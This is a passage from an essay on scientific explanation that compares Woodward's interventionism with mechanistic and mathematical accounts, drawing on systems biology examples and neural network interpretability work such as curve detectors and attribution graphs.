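The minimal definition requires only one correct contrast, so a relation can meet it and still be fragile. Woodward therefore treats invariance as a matter of degree. A relation may hold for a wide or narrow range of values of X, and under many or few changes in background conditions. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, gives the example of Huntington's disease. People with more than forty repeats of a short DNA sequence in the gene involved develop the disease in a wide range of environments and whatever their other genes. Most relations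 between genes and traits are much less stable. He holds that more stable relations give deeper explanations, other things being equal, partly because they carry over to new situations and are more useful for prediction and control. They need not be laws of nature, and he doubts that biology has many laws.

To see how a limited range affects an explanation, suppose that B is now 3 times the smaller of A and 2. One ReLU unit is enough to compute this, because

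B = 6 − 3 × ReLU(2 − A)

Raising A from 1 to 1.5 adds 1.5 to B, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds nothing. Someone who tested only values of A between 0 and 2 would conclude that B = 3A. If they instead set A to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and fitted a straight line to the results, they would get B = 1.2 + 1.5A.

| A | Actual B | B = 3A | B = 1.2 + 1.5A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
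| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 7.2 |

The fitted line accounts for 78% of the variation in B, but its slope of 1.5 is not the true slope anywhere. B = 3A is exactly right up to A = 2 and increasingly wrong after that. On Woodward's account, this equation explains why B is 3 when A is 1, but not why B is 6 when A is 3, where it gives 9. The statement "B is 6 whenever A is at least 2" gives the right value at A = 3 but includes no case in which B would have been different. The full relation explains B at both points.

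Lowering A to 1 changes B, and for Woodward one such intervention is enough to show that A has an effect on B. A researcher who tested only values above 2 would measure a slope of zero and might wrongly conclude that A has no effect. A flat slope shows only that small changes around the tested values make no difference to B.

Networks built from ReLU units behave like this in general. On any given input, each unit is either on and passes on its weighted sum unchanged, or off and passes on zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network computes a single weighted sum plus a constant, so every slope stays the same. When a unit switches, the network computes a different weighted sum, and the slopes can change. Such functions are piecewise linear, which means they consist of straight or flat pieces joined at their edges. In the example, the ReLU unit is on while A is below 2, and the slope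 is the product of the weights along the path from A to B, −1 × −3 = 3. Above 2, the unit is off and the slope is zero.

A measured slope therefore holds only within a region, and other activations can move the region's edge. Suppose B is 3 times the smaller of A and a third activation, C. The relation B = 3A then holds up to A = 5 when C is 5, but only up to A = 2 when C is 2. A researcher who happened to use inputs with a high C could find a perfect straight line, then see the relation fail on an input with a lower C, even though A is no higher than before.

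Transformers are less tidy. Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that attention compares activations at different positions by multiplying them together, then uses the results to set how much each position contributes. Its slopes can change gradually, without any unit switching on or off. The architecture doesn't guarantee a nearly straight line over a wide range, so a line like the ones for steering Llama towards moral concerns is an empirical finding about that range.

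### Interventionism applied to AI

Buijsman applies Woodward's definition to the relation between an algorithm's inputs and its outputs. Explaining an output requires a rule that matches the algorithm, within a chosen margin of error, on the actual input and on at least one other input that gives a different output. This requirement excludes some popular tools, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classification but don't show how the classification depends on them.

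This view also excludes explanations that give a contrasting case but no rule. LORE, a tool for explaining individual decisions, might report that an algorithm refused a loan to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and that an income above 900 would have changed the result. That report leaves open what happens between 800 and 900. A correct contrast can also be baffling. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue.

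The evidence from users is mixed. Buijsman cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people saw an algorithm's advice about insulin doses. Those who also saw two contrasting examples did no better than those who got no explanation at identifying the factor behind the advice or predicting what the system would do. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision. This suspicion, which they didn't test, fits Woodward's view that wider generalisations explain more.

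Width can't be the only measure of a good explanation, however. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it covers more cases correctly. A still wider generalisation is that the pigeon pecks in response to a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to its cerebellum. This covers even more cases but is a worse explanation of why it pecked at the card. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's account has no effective limits on which variables an explanation may use, and so can't identify the right level of abstraction. Buijsman adopts the philosopher Thomas Blanchard's reply that a good variable should also leave out alternatives irrelevant to the case at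 hand. This rules out the pigeon's list of triggers, but it adds a condition to Woodward's minimal definition.

Buijsman's version also needs care when the relation is between two activations, because finding that they match across inputs doesn't test whether the relation would survive intervention on one of them. A rule that matches an algorithm's outputs on different inputs has already passed a test by intervention, since anyone can set the inputs.

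Millière and Buckner discuss this problem for language models. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read some property of the text from a model's activations. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents it.

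The remedy that Millière and Buckner link most directly to Woodward is iterative nullspace projection. The researcher trains a probe for a property, removes from the activations whatever the probe was using, and repeats this with new probes until no probe of that kind can find the property. The researcher then runs the model from the altered activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Millière and Buckner compare this to an intervention that cuts one factor off from the system and leaves the other causal links in place. In one study they describe, researchers used a related method to make activations in the language model BERT misrepresent whether a word was inside a relative clause, and checked whether this affected the model's choice of singular or plural verbs.

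Suppose that in one round of the removal, a probe reads the direction used as an example earlier, with weights 0.6 and 0.8 on units whose activations are 5 and 10. The direction's activation is then 11. Removing it subtracts 11 × 0.6 = 6.6 from the first unit and 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 from the second, which leaves −1.6 and 1.2. The direction's activation is now 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. But if these are the outputs of ReLU units, no input could make the first one −1.6. The model's behaviour might change because it has lost the information or because it has received a value that never occurred in training. Millière and Buckner therefore require that such a disturbance not be enough to explain the change.

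They don't claim that passing these tests makes a relation a full explanation. In their view, interventions can show that a model uses some piece of information, but understanding the model also requires knowing the computational steps from input to output. They take their test of causation from Woodward and their standard of explanation from the mechanists.

### Does a dependence have to come with a "how"?

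Mechanists object that we can learn from an invariant relation that B depends on A without learning how. Rabiza describes the mechanist approach to AI with a borrowed slogan, "explaining why by explaining how". Woodward concedes part of the point, writing that a bare causal claim establishes only that B depends in some way on A in some conditions.

However, "how" can mean either the form of the dependence, such as whether B is three times A or A squared, or the route by which A affects B. The equation B = 3A gives only the form. In Woodward's example, people can establish by experiment that aspirin relieves headaches and still find it puzzling that swallowing a small white pill does so.

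He replies that the route makes an explanation deeper. A mechanistic explanation breaks the overall relation into intermediate links, and each link usually survives more changes than the whole chain does. His example is a Rube Goldberg machine in which turning the handle of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book, through steps that include a toy bus and a mousetrap. Cutting any string breaks the relation between the handle and the page but leaves most of the links intact. Similarly, if an experimenter holds M at 3 in the toy network with M in the middle, B no longer depends on A, but B = 2M still holds.

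Craver's argument that mechanisms show where relations fail fits this reply. Finding the mechanism is often the quickest way to learn where a relation fails, but an experimenter who knew nothing about M could still find the limit of B = 3A by setting A to −2 and looking at B.

The links in a circuit are also dependences. Woodward discusses a diagram of the genes that control early development in sea urchin embryos. Eric Davidson and colleagues disrupted the genes one at a time and drew an arrow from one gene to another when disrupting the first changed the activity of the second. They describe the resulting explanation as mechanistic. If relations established by intervention explained nothing, it would be hard to see how a diagram made of them could explain development.

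Machamer and Bogen's appeal to activities is weaker for an artificial network. When A feeds directly into B with weight 3, the only further steps to find are in the computer's hardware. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that walking through the arithmetic still doesn't answer the questions people have, such as whether the model is safe to deploy.

Some mechanists accept most of Woodward's reply. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, imagine someone heating a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law helps explain why the balloon popped, because it shows how volume depends on temperature, but it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated. They call the explanation of the pop etiological, meaning that it cites earlier causes, and say that the expansion of gases needs a constitutive explanation,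 which describes the parts of the gas and how they behave. They say Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement applies only to constitutive explanations.

This concedes much more than the claim that relations only constrain hypotheses. It means that if A affects B, the relation B = 3A can explain why B was 6 on one input and 3 on another, but not why B is three times A.

The same distinction settles much of a dispute about neuroscience. In *Explanation in Neurobiology* (2014), Woodward extended his account to models of the brain. Siegel and Craver quote a passage from the published version about network models that retrieve a whole memory from a partial cue. These models leave out many details of real neurons, but Woodward holds that they can still explain if they capture the dependency relations in real neural structures. Siegel and Craver agree, as long as the model represents something about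 how the brain's retrieval mechanism is organised. They say a model that only matches cues to memories redescribes the ability that needs explaining.

Siegel and Craver still doubt that Woodward's interventionist theory, which relates one variable to another, can simply be extended to the relation between a part and the behaviour of the whole. They note that removing a brain region might abolish a memory only because the operation caused swelling in a neighbouring region. This example is weak, because Woodward's conditions already exclude an intervention that affects the outcome by another route. Their general point is stronger, because most philosophers deny that parts cause the wholes they belong to.

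For artificial networks, an interventionist has a partial answer, which is to treat the slope of 3 as an outcome that depends on the weights. In the version with M, the slope is 1.5 × 2 = 3 for positive values of A, and changing the second weight from 2 to 4 would make it 6. Describing the parts in this way explains the slope by showing how it would have differed if the weights had been different. Woodward similarly suggested to Siegel and Craver that facts about the mechanism are conditions that must hold for the generalisation to be true. They accepted this but pointed out that many such conditions are not part of the mechanism. For example, the computer must have power for B to equal 3A, but the power supply is not part of the route from A to B.

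## The view that a diagram explains only together with its numbers

In the toy network, the slope of 3 depends on the weights, so a diagram without the weights doesn't determine the slope. Several philosophers of biology argue for a stronger claim about cells, that someone can know every part of a mechanism and every arrow between the parts and still be unable to tell whether the phenomenon would occur at all. Like the mechanists, they want explanations to describe real parts and their activities. But they count equations as part of the explanation, whereas Craver regards several well-known equations as descriptions of what needs explaining. Their examples come mostly from systems biology, which uses mathematical models to study networks of interacting molecules.

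### One part and one arrow

Imagine a protein that switches on its own production. Its circuit diagram has a single part, x, and a single arrow that leaves x and returns to it. If x also stands for the amount of the protein, a simple equation for it is

dx/dt = kx²/(1 + x²) − x

where dx/dt is the rate at which the amount changes over time. The first term is production, which is close to zero when there is little protein and approaches a maximum of k when there is a lot. The second term is loss, since the protein breaks down in proportion to how much of it there is. The amount stays constant, in what is called a steady state, when production equals loss.

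Zero is always a steady state, because without any protein there is neither production nor loss. For any other steady state, dividing by x and rearranging gives x² − kx + 1 = 0, so

x = (k ± √(k² − 4))/2

If k is 1.5, the number under the root is negative, so zero is the only steady state. If k is 2.5, the root is 1.5, which gives two more steady states, at 0.5 and 2.

| x | Production if k = 1.5 | Production if k = 2.5 | Loss |
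|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2.25 | 3 |

With k at 2.5, production is lower than loss just below 0.5 and higher than loss just above it. The steady state at 0.5 is therefore unstable, and any small change moves x further away from it. The one at 2 is stable, because x rises towards it from below and falls towards it from above. The cell can therefore remember a brief signal. A signal that raises x from 0 to 0.6 leaves it climbing to 2, where it stays after the signal has gone, while after a signal that raises x only to 0.4, x falls back to 0. With k at 1.5, the circuit diagram is the same, but loss exceeds production at every amount above zero, so x falls back to 0 after any signal.

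But the explanation doesn't need the exact value of k. Production divided by loss is kx/(1 + x²), which is largest at x = 1, where it equals k/2, so production can exceed loss only if k is greater than 2. A biologist who knew only that k was between 2.3 and 3 could explain why the cell has a memory. They could also predict that lowering k to 1.5 would erase the memory permanently, because x would fall to zero and stay there even if k were raised again.

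The shape of the response also matters. If production is kx/(1 + x), without the squares, the steady states are 0 and k − 1. When k is 2.5, even a trace of protein grows to a level of 1.5. No value of k gives two stable states, so a protein with this response can't store a memory, even though its diagram is the same.

A mechanist could reply that k and the squares describe how the protein activates itself, so a full description of the mechanism would include them. Machamer and colleagues included rates in a mechanism's organisation. This reply is right, but it implies the main point, that a drawing with labelled arrows is not yet a mechanistic explanation of the memory.

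### Whether the mechanism is enough

Biologists usually establish that a part belongs to a mechanism by removing or blocking it. Baetu (2013), in *The Mathematics of Molecular Mechanisms*, argues that such experiments can show that a mechanism is necessary for a phenomenon but not that it is sufficient. In the example of the self-activating protein, if an experimenter removes the arrow from a cell with k at 2.5, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x and the memory disappears, so the arrow is necessary. A cell with k at 1.5 has the same arrow but no memory, so the arrow is not sufficient. Baetu recommends building a mathematical model of the proposed mechanism and checking whether it produces the phenomenon in the right amount. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations can still be used this way for the nerve impulse.

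Baetu's main example is a gene-control system in white blood cells, which briefly switch on certain genes when they meet a pathogen. Textbooks explain this with a loop in which a protein called NF-κB turns on the genes, and one of them makes an inhibitor, IκB, which shuts NF-κB down. Experiments had confirmed that the loop is necessary. But mathematical models of such loops produce lasting oscillations, oscillations that die away, or a plateau, not the single burst of gene activity that biologists measured. In 2002, Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mismatch to two other forms of the inhibitor, which cells make whether or not NF-κB is active. Biologists knew about these forms but had largely ignored them. Cells with only the form made in the loop showed oscillations that died away, as the model predicted, and a model that included all three forms reproduced the burst.

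This is good evidence that numbers can reveal a gap in a diagram that looks complete. It also fits the view that quantitative relations only constrain hypotheses, since the result was a better diagram. The self-activating protein is harder to reconcile with that view, because its diagram is missing no parts.

Modelling also helps with what Baetu calls explanatory leakage, the problem that it's often unclear how many parts an explanation needs and how much detail about each. If a model with a few parts reproduces the phenomenon, researchers have some reason to stop adding more. That reason is only as good as the model's assumptions. Biologists rarely know how fast reactions run inside a living cell, and a model with enough adjustable constants may fit the data even if it gets the mechanism wrong. Baetu therefore says that inferences from a model to a cell need careful control.

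### Oscillations, teeth and cell death

Brigandt (2013), in *Systems biology and the limits of philosophical accounts of mechanistic explanation*, argues that equations are indispensable for some qualitative questions as well as for numerical ones, such as how high the burst of gene activity is. His first case is apoptosis, in which a cell destroys itself. A cell is either alive or undergoing apoptosis, and researchers explain this with a threshold, much as the threshold of 0.5 separates the two stable states of the self-activating protein. His second case is a model of how mammals' teeth develop, in which the outcome is sensitive to the parameter values. The third is the formation of segments in vertebrate embryos, which depends on regular oscillations of gene activity inside cells and on neighbouring cells oscillating in step.

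William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, whose main example is also oscillations, introduced the term "dynamic mechanistic explanation" for explanations that first break a system into parts and operations, then use a mathematical model to work out how these behave together over time. They apply this idea to circadian rhythms, the daily cycles in living things. Biologists had proposed mechanisms in which molecules inhibit their own production, and used models to test whether these mechanisms could keep oscillating. They also used models to compare ways of connecting nerve cells that might keep the cells' rhythms in step.

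To see why a model is needed, suppose a protein inhibits its own production after a delay, and its deviation from its usual level is always −g times the deviation an hour earlier. If the deviation starts at 8 and g is 0.5, the next values are −4, 2 and −1, and the rhythm dies out. If g is 1, the values alternate between 8 and −8 forever. A verbal description of the loop, from too much protein to too little and back again, is the same in both cases. Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, concludes more generally that a sequence of operations described only qualitatively can't explain what systems with feedback loops do.

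### Is it the mathematics that explains?

Tarik Issad and Christophe Malaterre agree that explaining complex systems requires equations, but they deny that the resulting explanations are still mechanistic. *Systems biology and mechanistic explanation* contrasts their view, which emphasizes how these explanations differ from mechanistic ones, with that of Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who emphasize the continuity between the two.

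Issad and Malaterre's example is insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar after a meal. Insulin binds to a receptor on a fat cell, a chain of proteins passes on the signal, and molecules that carry glucose move to the cell's surface. A reader can follow this causal story from beginning to end, and Issad and Malaterre accept that it explains why the cell takes up more glucose. They then ask why glucose uptake follows the curve over time that researchers measure. To explain the curve, researchers use a model that links the whole body, the fat tissue and the insulin receptor through many feedback loops, described by a large set of differential equations.

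Each equation has a causal reading, but the steps for solving them together, such as rewriting them as a matrix, don't correspond to anything in a cell. Issad and Malaterre conclude that the explanation gets its force from the mathematical derivation, which shows that the curve must follow from the equations.

In *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, Matthiessen argues that scientists construct and evaluate outlines of mechanisms partly through mathematical modelling, so there is no need for another kind of explanation. The argument uses regulatory networks in single-celled organisms as a test case, and responds to claims that mechanistic explanation fails for sufficiently complex systems.

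The self-activating protein supports this reply. If k is 2.5, x = 2 must mathematically be a steady state, but the value of k is a fact about the protein, and changing it changes what the cell does. A cell doesn't have to solve a quadratic equation for the solution to describe it. The solution shows that production exceeds loss when x is between 0.5 and 2, which is a causal fact about the cell. Issad and Malaterre require the variables and functions of an explanatory model to have a causal interpretation, so a formula that merely fitted the glucose curve would not count as an explanation for them either.

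Their challenge is more effective against the idea that a mechanism explains because people can follow it step by step, since nobody can do this with dozens of interacting feedback loops. In *Explanation of Molecular Processes without Tracking Mechanism Operation*, Brigandt goes further and argues that some explanations of molecular systems don't work by following a mechanism through time at all, whether in the mind or on a computer. The condition that k must exceed 2 is an example, because one can derive it without calculating the value of x at any moment, but it still explains the memory by what the protein does.

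### Curve detectors and hand-set weights

These arguments are about living cells, so they apply to artificial networks only by analogy. An image-recognition network such as InceptionV1 has no feedback loops, so it can't store a memory the way the protein does. One can still ask whether a diagram of the network's parts, without the weights, would show what a given unit responds to.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a good test, because researchers measured them unusually closely in 2020 and 2021. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) summarises the behaviour of ten units in layer 3b. Each unit prefers one orientation but otherwise responds to a wide variety of curves. Brightness, texture and colour make little difference, and together the units cover all orientations.

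Much of the evidence concerns a single unit, 379. It was active in only 11% of cases across a large set of images, and strong activations were much rarer. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without a curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Weak activations were more mixed, so the researchers also weighted each level of activation by its size and by how often it occurs. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation. Some of the rest was labelling error, since Cammarata had missed faint curves that were found on a closer look.

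The researchers also drew artificial curves so they could vary orientation and curvature separately. The best curve raised a curve detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and the units also responded to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. The verbal summary correctly describes what the units respond to most strongly, but it doesn't predict either result.

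The bias can determine whether a curve detector responds to a straight edge, just as it determined whether the car detector computed AND or OR. Suppose a unit checks five points along an arc and adds 1 for each point that has an edge at the right angle. A full curve scores 5, and a straight line that touches the arc might score 3. With a bias of −4, the activations are 1 for the curve and 0 for the line. With a bias of −1, they are 4 and 2, so the unit responds to straight edges too.

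In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a version of the circuit by hand, using a short program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers according to their account of how the curve detectors in InceptionV1 work. The artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of curve radii and orientations, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

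This is close to the test of sufficiency that Baetu asks for, and more direct than most tests in biology, because the researchers built a working version of the mechanism. It shows that the mechanism they describe, with suitable weights, is enough to produce the main pattern of responses, though not the insensitivity to colour and texture. The weights also don't have to match the originals exactly, just as any value of k above 2 gives the protein two stable states. The view that a diagram explains only together with its numbers is therefore most plausible if "numbers" can mean ranges and signs.

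Kästner and Crook illustrate their case for mechanistic interpretability with work from Distill, the online journal that published the curve-detector studies. They note that explanations of a whole model's organisation typically consist of diagrams and accompanying text. Judging by the curve detectors, such explanations also need some numbers, unless the text describes how strong the connections are.

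### A number on every arrow

Language models are harder to describe in this way, because attention makes the effect of one activation on another change from prompt to prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore draw a separate circuit, called an attribution graph, for each prompt. They applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

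They first train a substitute for the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that compute Δh in the formula given earlier. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using up to 30 million features. Training penalises activity so that only a few features are active at once. In the largest version for Haiku, an average of 235 are active for each piece of text. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP's output in that layer and every later one.

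For a given prompt, the researchers run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The attention patterns specify how much each position in the text draws on the others, and the model divides by the denominators to keep its activations on a steady scale. The researchers keep both fixed in the graph. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, so the substitute gives exactly the same answer as the model on that prompt.

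The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. A feature is inactive if its total input is below the threshold, and otherwise its activation equals that input. The number on the arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source. The quantity w(s→t), called a virtual weight, adds up the effects of all the direct routes from s to t, including routes through the fixed attention patterns. The researchers can find these numbers without disturbing one feature at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a free software library for drawing such graphs, explain that one backward pass through the network gives the exact direct effects of all earlier features on a chosen target.

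The number on an arrow is therefore a contribution, and the slope is w. In the toy network where A feeds directly into B, the slope is 3, but the number on the arrow is 6 when A is 2. Suppose a target has a threshold of 1 and receives input from a feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a feature with activation 3 and weight −0.2, and an error term of 0.3. Its input is 2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7, so it is active. If the activation of 4 drops to 1 and nothing else changes, the input is 0.2 and the target is inactive. The arrows are the same in both cases, so only the numbers explain why the target was active in the first and not in the second.

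An attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59 in Haiku has separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size. One feature on the last-digit path responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The graph was enough to predict which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

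Arithmetic also explains why the graph contains features for pairs of digits. A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of a separate contribution from each number. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both totals contain the same four contributions. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which equal 4 and 6. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs the features for pairs of digits as an intermediate step.

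### How far the numbers can be trusted

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, which leaves a large gap in what they explain. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it chose B. The graph traced this choice to a feature that responds to the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depends on where the model directs its attention. Hanna and colleagues point to later work by Kamath and colleagues (2025), who tried to fill the gap by adding features taken from the attention modules or from the list h that passes between layers.

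Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress those features. A graph of an answer about Michael Jordan would not normally show this suppression, even if the model would have declined to answer without it.

The error terms are substantial. The largest transcoders had an average reconstruction error, relative to output size, of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the answer came along paths from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. The graph scored 0.80 on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit when most of a feature's input is accounted for. When the error terms were removed and the attention patterns were free to change, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model chose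 the same next word as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

The numbers in the graph are exact only for the substitute on that prompt. To test whether the original model works the same way, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. Over more layers the differences accumulated. The directions remained related, but the sizes of the effects could be badly wrong. In a separate test, the researchers ranked how strongly one feature influences another, first using the graph and then by switching features off in the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72.

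The evidence for which features in the graph raise or lower others is stronger than the evidence for how much they do so, especially across many layers. This is a difficulty for the view that the numbers complete the explanation. But the amounts can also determine which features are active, since an input slightly below a feature's threshold leaves it inactive.

The diagrams that people read contain even less. Automatic pruning by default cuts the number of features and other nodes in a graph about tenfold, while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained, but the graph can still have tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues then group related features by hand and draw a few labelled boxes with arrows between them. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, partly because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting,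 such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Experiments on the boxes show that many of them matter to the answer, but Baetu's question of whether they would be enough to produce it is still unanswered.

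## The view that general laws can explain without a circuit

An attribution graph describes how one model handles one prompt, so it can't show why many different models behave alike. The three wirings of the toy network all give B = 3A, but only because someone chose the weights to make them match. If trained networks kept arriving at the same relation through different wirings, we would need an explanation that a diagram of any one network wouldn't provide. Some philosophers and scientists think a general law can provide it. They first argued this about brains and physical materials, and researchers have recently begun to look for such laws in artificial networks.

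### Divisive normalisation

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, builds the case on a formula from the study of vision. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to a bar at a particular place and angle. They explained this by the cell's inputs from an earlier stage, which add up when the bar lies in the right position. But a cell that prefers vertical bars responds less when a horizontal bar crosses the vertical one, and their account couldn't explain why. In 1992 David Heeger proposed that nearby cells also inhibit one another, so that the activity around a cell divides its response. In general form, the formula is

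R = γDⁿ / (σⁿ + ΣDₖⁿ)

where R is the cell's response and D is its drive, the input that excites it. The sum in the denominator runs over the drives of the cell itself and its neighbours. The gain γ sets the largest possible response, the constant σ prevents division by zero and affects how soon the response levels off, and the exponent n amplifies the drives.

Let the gain, constant and exponent all be 1. A cell with a drive of 3 and no active neighbours responds at 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. If the horizontal bar gives a neighbour a drive of 4, the first cell's response falls to 3/(1 + 3 + 4) = 0.375, though its own drive hasn't changed. The neighbour responds at 4/8 = 0.5. If higher contrast raises both drives tenfold, to 30 and 40, the responses rise only to about 0.42 and 0.56. These are still in the ratio of 3 to 4, so the cells still signal which bar is stronger without reaching their maximum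 response.

In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini suggested that a form of inhibition between cells carried out the division. If so, a drug blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA should have abolished the suppression, but it did not. Researchers continued to use the formula, and by 2012 they had applied it to smell in insects, the retina, hearing, attention and the control of movement by vision. The evidence suggested that different mechanisms performed the division in different places. By then Carandini and Heeger were calling it a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that the brain applies in many contexts.

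### What the formula leaves to the circuit

Two invented circuits show how different wiring can produce the same formula. In the first, an inhibitory cell adds up the drives to two visual cells and divides each drive by 1 plus the total. In the second, the inhibitory cell receives only the visual cells' responses and adds them up, and each visual cell multiplies its drive by 1 minus that total. With drives of 3 and 4, the first circuit gives responses of 3/8 = 0.375 and 4/8 = 0.5. The second settles at the same responses, because they add up to 0.875 and each drive is therefore multiplied by 0.125. The two circuits also agree for every other pair of drives.

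The two circuits respond differently if an experimenter silences the neighbour's response but leaves its drive at 4. In the first circuit, the other cell stays at 0.375 because the inhibition depends on drives. In the second, it rises to 0.75. Predicting this result requires knowing the wiring, but even full knowledge of both wirings doesn't explain why two such different circuits ended up with the same formula.

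Chirimuuta answers that both would serve the same function. Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to be alike, so cells that respond to neighbouring points would send much the same signal. In simulations by Schwartz and Simoncelli in 2001, normalisation made the responses of cells in early vision and hearing more independent, which lets the same number of cells convey more information. Chirimuuta calls this an efficient coding explanation. Different neural systems have similar coding problems, and they converge on the same solution using whatever mechanisms they have.

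Chirimuuta's other example, the Gabor function, is further from any mechanism. The function is a wave that fades out with distance from its centre, and it describes fairly accurately the regions of the visual field that Hubel and Wiesel's cells respond to. None of its parameters stands for a part of a cell or circuit, so it fails Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement outright. But it minimises the joint uncertainty about where a pattern is and how fine its detail is. Chirimuuta argues that if the brain had no use for information about fineness, the cells should have had regions that minimised uncertainty about position alone. This answers a question about what would have been different, as Woodward requires of an explanation.

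This is a good argument that something other than a circuit can explain a quantitative relation, but a weaker argument that the relation is itself an explanation. In both examples, the formula is what needs explaining, and the explanation is the formula's advantage together with some process, such as evolution or development, that pushes cells towards it. Chirimuuta leaves that process unspecified and compares the resulting explanation to what the biologist Ernst Mayr called ultimate causes, which concern how an organism came to have a feature. Such causes don't explain why a particular cell responded at 0.375 and not 0.75 a moment ago. In an artificial network, the analogous process is training, which researchers can record step by step.

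### Minimal models

For some physical laws, physicists can derive mathematically why microscopic details don't matter. Near a critical point, where the difference between two phases of a material disappears, many materials with quite different microscopic structures follow laws with the same exponent. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a drastically simplified model can explain such behaviour. In their view, it explains because there is an account of why a whole class of systems will behave alike on a large scale despite their small-scale differences, not because it has features in common with real systems.

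The nerve gates in Levy's reading of Hodgkin and Huxley give a small example of how a general law can explain without a circuit. With a hundred times as many gates, the relative variation in how many are open falls to a tenth, just as the relative variation in the number of heads does with a hundred times as many coin tosses.

Ross applies the idea to a mathematical model in neuroscience and argues that the mechanist framework can't accommodate the model's explanation. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* generalises the point to scientific practice. It argues that modellers often look for a simple model in the same universality class as the system they study, rather than for causes that different systems share. A universality class is a set of systems that behave alike despite their physical differences.

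*On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (Lange, 2015) raises two serious objections to Batterman and Rice's view. One is that it can't account for the direction of explanation. If a model explains a fluid because both belong to the same class, the fluid ought to explain the model equally well. The other is that their view risks becoming the one they reject, on which a model explains its target by sharing its relevant features. The gates support this second objection. What they are made of is irrelevant because they all share the relevant feature of opening and shutting independently. If they all opened and shut together, a million of them would vary as much, relative to the average, as a single gate does.

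Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscience has nothing like the physicists' derivations and appeals to the shared coding problem instead. The case for canonical computations therefore depends on two empirical claims, that the same formula holds in different systems and that the mechanisms in those systems differ.

### The mechanists' reply

A mechanist can say that the normalisation formula is just an abstract description of mechanisms. The sum in the denominator stands for inhibition by neighbouring cells, as Hodgkin and Huxley's conductances stood for channels nobody had yet found. Chirimuuta rejects this reading because the mechanisms differ too much between systems, even when described abstractly. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* sides with the mechanists, arguing that computational neuroscientists don't necessarily use a distinct kind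 of explanation just because the circuits differ.

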